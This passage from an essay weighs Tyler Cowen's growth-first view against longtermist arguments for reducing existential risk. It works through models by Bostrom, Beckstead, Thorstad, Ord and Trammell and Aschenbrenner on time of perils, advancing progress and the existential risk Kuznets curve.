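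He again expected war to be the cause. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over history, but Cowen thinks Pinker's data fit equally well with major wars becoming rarer but each worse than the last. He asked what would happen once a nuclear weapon cost $50,000.

This is a much darker forecast than the one he gave Wiblin. If the yearly risk is constant and the average wait is 750 years, the chance of collapse within a thousand years is about 74%. "At least 10%" allows for that but would be a strange way to describe it. Cowen may have become more pessimistic, or he may never have had a precise forecast in mind.

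Cowen half treats this number as a joke, but his case for putting growth first depends on it. He told Patel that his argument needs a time horizon that is neither too long nor too short. If civilisation could last for an extremely long time, people would care only about safety. If it were about to end, growth would have no time to compound. He made a similar concession at a seminar of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. According to James Risberg's summary, Cowen accepts that existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long periods, and says his model works best for people who expect a more modest future.

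Cowen can forecast a short future for civilisation and still use a zero discount rate, because that rate sets how much the well-being of people in the year 2900 counts, not how likely they are to exist. If civilisation lasts another 750 years on average, it has an 88% chance of surviving the next century and a 51% chance of surviving the next five. Weighting future well-being by these chances has the same effect as discounting it by about 0.13% a year, roughly a quarter of the Treasury's rate for pure time preference. Cowen and Parfit recommended allowing for uncertainty directly in this way.

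But people may be able to reduce the risk of collapse. If the yearly risk were halved, the average wait for a collapse would double to 1,500 years. Cowen's view gives people a strong reason to try, because it doesn't treat the year 2900 as less important just for being far away, as pure time preference does. He can take a short future as given only if people can do little to prevent war.

### The St Andrews talk

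At St Andrews, Cowen praised effective altruism for attracting talented young people and fully supported its work on malaria nets and pandemic preparation, but he was more sceptical of its heavy emphasis on existential risk. One of his complaints was that effective altruists don't take existential risk seriously enough. He argued that even a tiny yearly chance of a major nuclear war adds up over the centuries, so the world as we know it will probably last less than a thousand years. He compared plans to colonise the galaxy in 30,000 years to Pascal's wager.

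By now Cowen was also clearer that a major nuclear war, though it probably wouldn't kill everyone, would set humanity back many millennia, with no obvious way to recover. The survivors would also be unable to deflect an asteroid. Some effective altruists worried more about AI, but he was at least 50 times more worried about nuclear war than they were. He could see the case for stopping AI development if a magic wand could stop it everywhere, but without one he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

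Cowen named Ukraine and Taiwan as the most likely causes of a nuclear war. He wanted more people to study both, but thought that neither he nor effective altruism had anything particular to add. He argued that once war is the main danger, work on existential risk becomes ordinary foreign policy and no longer makes the movement special.

That may be true of the movement, but a danger doesn't matter less because diplomats already work on it. If war is the most likely way for civilisation to end, preventing it deserves a great deal of money and talent, whoever does the work. Cowen's better argument is that nobody knows which efforts would help prevent war. But this favours growth only if people know much more about how to speed up growth, which Cowen doubts.

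## Why do others put survival before speed?

If civilisation will probably end within a thousand years, as Cowen expects, growth and safety have similar claims to priority. If it could last far longer, a simple argument puts safety well ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes that argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with a case for speed. He imagines people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10 trillion stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

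Bostrom concludes the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring settlement forward or set it back by years or decades at most. Delay therefore costs a sliver of the future, and extinction costs all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and he tells utilitarians to concentrate on minimising the risk. ("Astronomical waste" strictly means the cost of delay, but as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, people often use the phrase for the cost of extinction.)

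### How much delay is a percentage point worth?

The argument doesn't depend on settling galaxies. Suppose that progress eventually levels off, and that each year after that has the same value, v. Humanity will enjoy T such years unless an early catastrophe prevents it. If the chance of avoiding that catastrophe is p, the expected value of the future is pvT. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% raises p from 0.80 to 0.81:

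$$\frac{0.81\,vT}{0.80\,vT} = 1.0125$$

The future is now worth 1.25% more in expectation, however long it lasts. Reaching the plateau early adds a fixed number of good years, and the longer the future, the smaller the share of it those years make up.

| Length of the future | Arriving this much earlier would do as much good as the cut in risk |
|---|---|
| 700 years | About 9 years |
| 10,000 years | 125 years |
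| 1 million years | 12,500 years |
| 1 billion years | 12.5 million years |

A delay of almost the same length would cancel the benefit of the cut. The first row is close to Cowen's forecast, and the choice there is difficult because a safety policy that held back progress by 15 years would do more harm than the percentage-point cut would do good. In the last row, no delay that people could plausibly cause would come close to cancelling the benefit. Cowen and Bostrom could accept this calculation and disagree only about the value of T.

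Safety would lose its huge advantage if growth today made every later year better for ever, including the years on the plateau. If each year were 1% better, the gain would be 1% of pvT, compared with 1.25% from the cut in risk. Both gains are proportional to T, so the length of the future doesn't affect the comparison. If each year were 2% better, growth would beat the one-percentage-point cut in risk. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, describes the value of the future as the area under a curve, equal to its length times its average height. Raising the whole curve by a fixed proportion adds more area the longer the curve is, just as preventing extinction does.

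A reform that permanently raises the growth rate may still not improve life for every later generation. Suppose income stops making life better once it reaches 1,000 times today's level. Income would get there in about 349 years at 2% growth and about 280 years at 2.5%. A reform that raised growth from 2% to 2.5% would make people much better off before year 349, but everyone born after that would live just as they would have without it. The total gain would be worth less than 69 extra years at the highest level of well-being, which is a lot over Cowen's seven centuries but almost nothing over a billion years.

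### Changing where history goes

The philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), centers on the distinction between speeding up development, which moves the world faster along the same path, and a "trajectory change", which alters the path itself. Thomas Edison mainly sped up development, because someone else would have invented the light bulb later if he had not. The United States Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and it still affects policy today. Preventing extinction would be the most extreme trajectory change.

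Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it gets that far, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Together, these chances imply an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years, while he thinks this generation could speed up progress by decades at best.

Nearly all of those 10,000 years come from the one chance in 10,000 that humanity lasts 100 trillion years. If it could last only a billion, the same 1% chance would give an expected future of 10 million years, and the one-in-a-million cut in risk would be worth 10 years, no better than a successful effort to speed up progress. A cut of a whole percentage point would still be worth far more than faster progress, but Beckstead's own comparison depends on the kind of remote possibility that Cowen refuses to bet on.

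Beckstead leaves room for work on problems other than extinction. Better values or political systems might make the whole future a thousandth better, and might be easier to achieve than a comparable cut in risk. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview published by the AI research institute MIRI, he contrasts a future dominated by conflict and poor decisions with one dominated by altruism and wisdom. Humanity survives in both, but the second could be much better. Cowen could argue that wealth leads to the second, since he believes richer societies are kinder and more creative. But for that argument to work, these benefits would have to outlast any head start in income, and his evidence of persistence covers centuries at most.

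Faster development could also matter because it changes the risk of extinction. Beckstead illustrates this with a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next 100 years, a 1% chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that such a war kills everyone. If people got through this period in 99 years and the risk of war fell by a hundredth, an expected future of 10 billion years would grow by 100 years, a hundred times the year saved. Beckstead is open to a rival calculation in which faster development shortens the expected future by 100 years, but he doubts that the two effects cancel out. If the future is long, the case for growth therefore depends more on whether it makes the world safer than on the income it brings.

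### What if the danger never passes?

The last row of the table assumes that humanity will last a billion years once it gets past an early danger. The philosopher David Thorstad asks what happens if each century is as dangerous as this one. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model of Ord's in which every century of human life has value v and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

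$$V[W] = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century and the expected value of everything after it, which together come to v/r. The value of the action X is therefore

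$$V[X] = fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

In this model, the value of removing a given fraction f of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and these two effects cancel exactly. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% removes a twentieth of it (f = 0.05), so the cut is worth a twentieth of a century, or 5 years. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century.

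This fits Bostrom's arithmetic, because a constant risk of 20% a century gives an expected future of 400 years, and 1.25% of that is five years. In Jones's formula, a permanent 10% rise in income over those 400 years is worth about six years of today's well-being. If Thorstad is right to assume a constant risk, a good one-off economic reform can be about as valuable as cutting extinction risk by one percentage point.

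Thorstad also tries assumptions that should help the longtermist. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. With no growth in value, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century adds only five-ninths of the present century's value. The results become astronomical only if the risk is low to begin with. If the risk is 0.2% a century and value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 times as much as the present century. Thorstad concludes that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to regard each effort to reduce the danger as astronomically valuable.

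### The time of perils

Longtermists can escape this conclusion if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some put limits on these technologies and pass safely through the "time of perils", while others perish. In Thorstad's version, the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

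$$V[X] = fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{SAFE}}$$

V<sub>SAFE</sub> is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is always less than one century, but the second can be enormous. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
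|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The argument for putting survival first works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does today, so he might as well enjoy himself.

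Bostrom's conclusion still holds almost in full under favourable enough assumptions. If the high risk lasts two centuries and then falls to one in 10 million a century, humanity can expect about a billion years of safety. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% would then be worth 8 million years.

There is less evidence for the hypothesis than its importance would suggest. People usually think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to control it. Thorstad finds this hope short on detail and tests it by considering greater international unity. A government responsible for 5% of the world's people would have 20 times as many to protect if it cared about everyone. For China or India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.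 He thinks even the larger increase falls far short of what is needed. A twentyfold increase in the stakes need not produce a twentyfold fall in risk, so this argument isn't conclusive, but longtermists still have to explain how wisdom would make the world thousands of times safer.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Most of the danger he sees comes from engineered diseases and AI, which could probably reach a colony on Mars. Colonies light years apart would be safer, but they are millennia away, and the perils have to end soon. Rendall (2024) notes in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that solving one risk is not enough, because all of them have to fall.

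Thorstad thinks more highly of Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that people will buy more safety as they get richer, but he doubts governments will spend the money as well as the model requires. He doesn't consider that advanced AI might manage the other risks for humanity. This is a serious omission, because such an AI could end the dangerous period quickly and keep the risk very low afterwards.

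A longtermist who maximises expected value doesn't need to think a short time of perils is likely. If that hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true, the percentage point worth 8 million years is still worth 80,000 years in expectation, compared with 5 years if the risk is constant. To overturn that result, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is almost certainly false. His argument is more persuasive to people who, like Cowen, won't let a small chance of an enormous future decide everything.

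### Would the world recover from a smaller catastrophe?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also accuses longtermists of neglecting population dynamics. This matters for Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that all generations count equally but ask whether the population would recover.

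Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care mainly about people alive now and have already spread their safety budgets sensibly. An extra dollar then saves the same expected number of present lives whichever danger it goes to. A donor who cares about every generation should therefore look for the losses that last longest. Alexandrie and Eden measure this by dividing the percentage of all current and future lives lost in a disaster by the percentage of current lives lost. The ratio is 1 for extinction, because both percentages are 100. For smaller disasters, it depends on how many children the survivors have.

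- If natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land and income each and raise larger families until numbers recover. The ratio is below 1, so preventing extinction is the better investment.
- If social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would have been for as long as those norms last. The ratio is 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, a standard economic account of fertility, survivors earn higher wages and may have fewer children so that they can work more. Alexandrie and Eden find that disasters killing more than about 13% of people then cause an even larger percentage loss in the long run. The ratio is highest when about 35% die.

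They warn against relying on those exact percentages. Their more general result concerns a war that kills half of all people and destroys half of all capital, such as factories and machines. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and the number of children people choose to have stay the same. Standard economic models then predict a permanently smaller population, which makes preventing such a war as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

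The same reasoning makes some ordinary spending look extremely effective. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and adding one person's share of the world's capital costs about $40,000. If the Barro-Becker model holds for ever, doing both makes every later generation slightly larger. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that this would produce about 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as preventing biological disasters, based on the estimates in Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021).

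This is another form of the exception to Bostrom's argument, a tiny proportional gain that lasts for the whole future. It does little to support Cowen's case, though, because the extra people and capital arrive together, so income per person stays the same. The estimate also depends on one theory of family size remaining true for as long as humanity exists. Alexandrie and Eden do not take their estimate literally, and they accept that natural resource limits may eventually matter again, in which case populations would recover.

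A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the published version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, notes that pandemic preparedness makes mild outbreaks, severe ones and extinction all less likely, so a donor can't pay for protection against a disaster of only one size. This makes it harder to show either that preventing extinction is the best use of money or that something else is better. For nuclear war and pandemics, the choice between preventing collapse and preventing extinction may hardly matter, because much of the same work does both.

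### What if people alive now count for more?

All these calculations give great weight to people who may never exist. Some philosophers hold "person-affecting" views, on which morality is mainly about making people's lives better, and creating additional happy people has little or no value. On these views, extinction would be terrible mostly because it harmed the people alive at the time. Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years of life for each of the 6 billion people living in 2003. He considered this disaster roughly as large as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

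For someone with 40 years left to live, removing one percentage point of immediate extinction risk adds an expected 0.4 years of life, while a permanent 10% rise in income is worth about 0.6 years in Jones's formula with gamma at 1. Safety can still be the better investment if it is cheap enough. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, written when 7.6 billion people were alive, argues that even fairly small cuts in the risk of so many premature deaths could be highly cost-effective.

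Speed becomes even more attractive if new technology might greatly extend the lives of people already born. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below 1%. Those people could die in a global catastrophe or of old age before the technology arrives, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two dangers. Cowen can't make much use of this argument, because his case for growth begins by giving future people's well-being full weight.

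Beckstead thinks strict person-affecting views have obviously implausible implications about extinction. More moderate views hold that creating a happy person is good, but less good than helping someone who already exists. He replies that this discount only multiplies the value of the future by some fraction, which changes little unless the fraction is extremely small. In the favourable version of the time of perils, a percentage point of risk was worth 8 million years. If future people counted for a thousandth as much as present people, it would still be worth about 8,000 years.

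## Is progress worth speeding up if it brings the end closer?

Bostrom and Beckstead both accept that faster progress does some good, but argue that safety does far more. Ord questions whether faster progress does any good. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research group Forethought, he accepts that progress in science, technology and values has made people's lives longer, freer and more prosperous. But he argues that if progress also brings forward the end of humanity, speeding it up can make the future worse overall, even though life improves faster until then.

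### Skipping a year

Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including technology, income, institutions and morals, one year ahead of where it would have been. The head start lasts, so people in 2100 live as they would otherwise have lived in 2101.

The value of speeding up progress depends on how humanity ends. Economists would call the end exogenous if something outside human control, such as the death of the sun, sets its date. They would call it endogenous if it comes when civilisation reaches a certain stage, for example when somebody invents a weapon that is bound to kill everyone. In that case, reaching each stage a year earlier also brings the end forward by a year.

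A world with only five years left shows the difference. Its quality of life rises from 1 to 10, and would stay at 10 for at least another year if the world went on.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| One year ahead, end fixed | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| One year ahead, end moves | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | – | 23 |

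If the end date is fixed, skipping ahead a year replaces a year at quality 1 with an extra year at quality 10, a gain of 9. If the end also comes a year sooner, the first four years are better by 9 in total, but the world loses a fifth year worth 10. The net loss is 1, the value of the skipped year. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

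Ord proves the general result with areas under a curve. Let v₀ be the value of a year today and v<sub>τ</sub> the value of a year at the end date, τ. He cuts the area into three pieces: A is the first slice, as wide as the head start δt; B is everything from there to the end date; and C is the slice that would have come next if humanity had carried on. Without a head start, the future is worth V = A + B. With one, it is worth V*:

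$$\text{Fixed end:}\quad V^* = B + C, \qquad V^* - V = C - A \approx (v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t$$

$$\text{Moving end:}\quad V^* = B, \qquad V^* - V = -A \approx -v_0\,\delta t$$

B cancels out in both cases, so the length of the future and its ups and downs make no difference. If the end moves, it doesn't matter how good the final years are either.

Economists have mostly missed this because their models usually let progress continue forever. In those models there is always a better year to bring forward, so skipping a year never results in a loss. Ord says this reminds him of a Ponzi scheme.

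### How likely does a moving end have to be?

If q is the chance that the end moves, the expected gain from a one-year head start in this example is

$$9(1-q) - q = 9 - 10q$$

This is positive as long as q is below 90%. In general, the break-even value of q is 1 − v₀/v<sub>τ</sub>. The 90% threshold seems to favor progress, since few people could be 90% sure how humanity will end.

But the example assumes that all kinds of progress advance together, that the head start lasts until the end without changing q or adding any new danger, and that the end moves by a full year or not at all. Most importantly, it assumes that the last year before a fixed end is ten times as good as this one, which is hard to justify from income alone. In Jones's formula with gamma at 1, even a 100-fold rise in consumption raises well-being only from 6 to 10.61, which puts the break-even chance at 43%. With gamma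 at 2, the break-even chance is at most 14%. Raising well-being tenfold, to 60, with gamma at 1 would take roughly a 10²³-fold rise in consumption. Such an improvement would have to come from a larger population, if that counts, or from things like creativity and discovery that Cowen values for their own sake.

Civilisation might also decline slowly as the stars go out. If its last year were worse than this one, a lasting head start would do harm even if the end date were fixed. Ord points out that the most valuable head start would last until humanity's peak and then fade.

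The present year could have negative value too. If the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good about human life today, skipping a year is a benefit, provided that progress eventually ends factory farming.

### Which endings move?

Ord's essay for Forethought separates possible endings for humanity whose dates are fixed, such as the death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano, from those that would come sooner if progress were faster. The scenarios in the second group include nuclear war and other man-made catastrophes, using up resources too early, and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence. Questions about extinction that usually seem esoteric therefore help decide whether faster progress is good. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* likewise treats extinction as the main issue in deciding whether to speed up science.

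Ord doesn't estimate how likely each group is. His risk estimates for the next century, one in six overall and one in 10,000 from natural causes, imply that if humanity is destroyed this century, it will almost certainly have destroyed itself. If everyone who gets through the century survives until something external stops them, the chance that faster progress brings the end closer is only about one in six, and a one-year head start is worth about 7 present years in the example. But if each new stage of technology keeps bringing dangers as large as today's, the chance that natural causes end humanity first is only about one in 1,700. Speeding up progress would then break even only if the last year were about 1,700 times as good as this one. So whether the time of perils is temporary can determine whether speeding up progress helps or harms, as well as affecting the value of safety work.

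Nuclear war is harder to classify than Ord's list suggests, because Cowen's two reasons for expecting a terrible war have opposite implications for speeding up progress. If the cause is cheaper weapons, faster progress brings the war closer. But if the cause is a small yearly chance that adds up, and that chance is the same at every level of technology, faster progress doesn't bring the war closer, and people live better until it comes.

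Ord says he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad, and he does not claim that standing still would be better. In the five-year example, a world frozen at quality 1 would have to last 24 years to match the total that progress achieves in five. If progress is as fragile as Crawford believes, protecting it could be well worthwhile even if progress eventually destroys us.

Even someone who is sure that faster progress brings the end closer has little reason to hold progress back now. A one-year delay today adds a year at quality 1, but the same delay just before the end adds a year at quality 10. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post that replies to Ord, mentions in passing that the ideal might be to stop just short of the fatal technology and stay there for a while. However, it is hard to know when that point has come.

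### Speeding up for good

Ord calls a one-off head start an "advancement". He calls it a "speed-up" when history runs faster from now on, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. A "gain" makes every future year better by a fixed amount, and an "enhancement" by a fixed percentage. The table compares them for a future that starts at quality 1, averages 5 and ends at 10.

| Change | Value if the future lasts 1,000 years | Value if it lasts 1 million years |
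|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, end fixed | +9 | +9 |
| One-year advancement, end moves | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, end fixed | about +50 | about +50,000 |
| 1% speed-up, end moves | about −50 | about −50,000 |
| Gain of 0.01 in every year | +10 | +10,000 |
| 1% enhancement | +50 | +50,000 |

Cowen's strongest claims are about permanently faster growth, which is closest to a speed-up, so his argument would be weakened much more if the end also came sooner. If a reform raised growth from 2% to 2.5%, income would reach each level in about four-fifths of the time. If everything else sped up in proportion, including the end, a 750-year future would shrink to 600 years. People would live at all the same levels of wealth, but for a fifth less time at each.

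Ord doubts that many reforms are true speed-ups. If someone else would have made the same change later, making it now only brings it forward, so it counts as an advancement. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, which suggests that it was bound to happen. Scholars are less sure about the Industrial Revolution, and the phonetic alphabet appeared only once. The same reasoning applies to gains. Saving a species from extinction counts as a gain, but a scientific discovery or an invention like Edison's light bulb usually doesn't, because someone else would have made it later. Even advancements are hard to achieve on a large scale. Ord thinks that moving everything forward by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive, so a realistic project might manage a few days.

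### Can the case for progress be saved?

An economist might answer Ord by discounting the future. Suppose that quality of life rises steadily from 1 to 10 over 750 years, and that advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year closer. The advancement then lowers total well-being by 1, the equivalent of one present year. But at the Treasury's 0.5% rate of pure time preference, it counts as a gain of about two present years, because the improvements come early and the lost year comes last. Ord replies that this turns the case for progress into a case for robbing later generations, justified only by not caring much about them. Cowen rejects pure time preference, so he can't use this defence and is more exposed to Ord's argument than most economists.

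A better reply is that more is at stake if the end is fixed. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that a civilisation which avoids destroying itself has probably spread further, governed itself better and had longer to improve. Worlds with a fixed end should therefore contain much more value, so if fixed and moving ends are equally likely, we should speed up progress. In the post's counterexample, moving ends are 15 times as likely and worlds with fixed ends are only 10 times as valuable, so we should slow progress down.

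But the comparison should use what an advancement gains, not the total value of a world. In Ord's algebra, that gain is only the difference in value between the final year and the present one, however long the world lasts. At odds of 15 to 1 that the end moves, progress breaks even if the final year is 16 times as good as this one. The post's conclusion is still reasonable, because the loss if the end moves is never more than the value of the skipped year, while the possible gain if it stays fixed has no such limit.

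That limit holds only if hurrying adds no danger, and the post admits that people who hurry tend to reflect less and make more mistakes. If the rush slightly raises the chance of extinction, it puts the whole future at risk, not just one year. With an average quality of 5, an added risk of about one in 400 would cancel a gain of 9 if the future would otherwise last 750 years. If it would otherwise last a million years, an added risk of about one in 550,000 would be enough.

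The end might also move only part of the way. If a one-year advancement brings it forward by a fraction k of a year, the change in value is

$$(1-k)\,v_\tau - v_0$$

With a final quality of 10, progress is worth speeding up as long as each year gained brings the end forward by less than about 11 months. With the final quality that Jones's formula gives for people 100 times richer, the limit is about five months. This makes the question less stark, but somebody still has to estimate how much sooner the end would come for each year gained.

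Progress could even postpone the end by protecting humanity from natural disasters. Ord welcomes the idea but thinks natural risk is too low for this to matter much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. Even if technology will one day remove all of that risk, getting that technology a year sooner makes up for the skipped year only if the future is worth more than 870,000 years like this one. Anyone who expects such a future has much more reason to worry about the man-made risks that the same progress might bring. Ord is also open to advancing only the safer kinds of progress, but notes that this is a different proposal from advancing all of it.

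The most promising reply is that a head start might let humanity skip some danger as well as some good. Suppose that the coming year carries a risk r of extinction, and that an advancement means nobody has to live through it. If the rest of the future is worth W, the change in value is

$$rW - v_0$$

At a risk of 20% a century, a one-year advancement has positive value if W is worth more than about 450 present years. If W is worth 4,500 present years, the advancement is worth 9 present years, even though every later danger also arrives a year early. Ord accepts that an advancement could be good for this reason.

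Whether speeding up progress makes humanity safer depends on where the danger comes from. Nuclear arsenals are dangerous every year they exist, so reaching a safer world sooner removes some of the risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if humanity will carry out a dangerous experiment only once, and it is equally risky whenever it happens, doing it earlier leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If the experiment is moved up a year and ends in catastrophe, humanity loses that year.

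## Does a richer world buy more safety than it loses?

Ord's moving end date assumes that humanity destroys itself at some stage of progress. Growth could also help prevent this, because richer people will give up more to stay alive. Jones (2016) explains in *Life and Growth* that consumption has diminishing returns within any one year, since a person can eat only so many dinners, but an extra year of life adds another year of consumption.

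Suppose gamma is 2 in Jones's formula. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, or $240,000. If her consumption doubles, an extra dollar does her only a quarter as much good, while her well-being rises from 6 to 6.5. A year of life is then worth about $1.04 million to her, more than four times as much as before. With gamma at 1, it would be worth about $535,000 after the same doubling, so the value of life would rise only slightly faster than consumption.

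So if gamma exceeds 1, people should spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Jones concludes that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below what is feasible. In a shorter article also called *Life and Growth*, he notes that health care has taken a rising share of GDP in every OECD country with data for the period. That fits the theory, but health care mostly benefits the patient, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, including people who refuse to pay for it.

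### Getting through the danger sooner

Aschenbrenner (2020) applied this idea to existential risk in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, where inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In the December 2024 version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology advances by itself and a planner decides how safely to use it.

They begin without the planner. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. The chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe is

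$$S_\infty = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt$$

The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future years. If a dangerous period of technological development carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and lasts 100 years, it adds 0.1 to X, which means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe during that period. If humanity gets through the period in 50 years at the same annual hazard, it adds only 0.05, and the chance falls to 4.9%.

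Faster progress can therefore make the next few decades more dangerous and still lower the total risk, because it brings the worst years forward but also makes them pass more quickly. Stopping progress leaves humanity facing the same annual risk forever. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 years and almost zero after 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

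A temporary burst of progress lowers the total risk only if later technology is safe enough for X to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, and the burst only changes when it happens. A permanent acceleration can do more, because it shortens every later stage. If the hazard is falling towards zero too slowly for X to be finite, permanently faster progress can make X finite and give humanity a chance of survival it would otherwise lack. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the planner to explain why the hazard might eventually fall.

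### What a society gives up

Technology determines how much people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of that amount, where x is between 0 and 1:

$$C_t = A_t x_t$$

At x = 0.9, society gives up a tenth of its possible consumption. It might do so by banning a profitable but risky process, or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

$$\delta(A_t, x_t) = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha} x_t^{\beta}, \qquad \bar\delta > 0,\quad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1$$

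Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if people keep giving up the same fraction. Because β is greater than α, people can lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and putting all the gains from technology into safety. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If consumption stays the same, x halves and so does the hazard. Because β is also greater than 1, the first sacrifices reduce the hazard most.

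The planner chooses x to maximise expected well-being, discounting the future at a rate ρ. Technology grows at a constant rate g, and γ is the gamma in Jones's formula. If γ is below 1, ρ must also exceed (β − α)(1 − γ)g/β, or no best policy exists.

### Why the risk rises and then falls

A poor society needs extra consumption urgently and has a less valuable future to lose. The planner therefore adopts every new technology immediately, keeping x at 1, and the hazard grows at α times the growth rate of technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future becomes more valuable. Eventually the planner would rather give up a little consumption than accept more danger, so x starts to fall. If γ exceeds 1, x falls fast enough to bring the hazard down towards zero.

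Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises with income and then falls. The risk curve would explain why humanity might be living through a single time of perils.

Their simulation starts in 1949, with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and both growth and the discount rate at 2%. In this simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at just under 0.2% in around 25 years, and humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65%. A ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In Ord's terms, the leap makes up for the ten skipped years if the rest of the future is worth more than about 900 years like this one.

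The benefit takes a long time to arrive. With the same parameters, stopping at today's technology would be safer than growing for roughly the first 250 years. After 750 years, the chance of having survived would be about 67% with growth and 45% without it. Growth would therefore be the safer choice over the 700 or 800 years that Cowen half seriously gives humanity, but for anyone who cares only about people alive today, it would just raise the risk. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the first version asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when debates about AI usually concern the next 20 to 100. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* wrote that stagnation might be better if risk still has very far to rise before it peaks.

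The simulated planner also gives up a growing share of possible consumption. In the long run x, the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy, falls by 1.2% a year, so it halves about every 58 years. Consumption still grows, but at 0.8% a year instead of 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that growth lowers risk largely because it brings forward the day when regulation becomes severe, so their argument does not support growth with light regulation.

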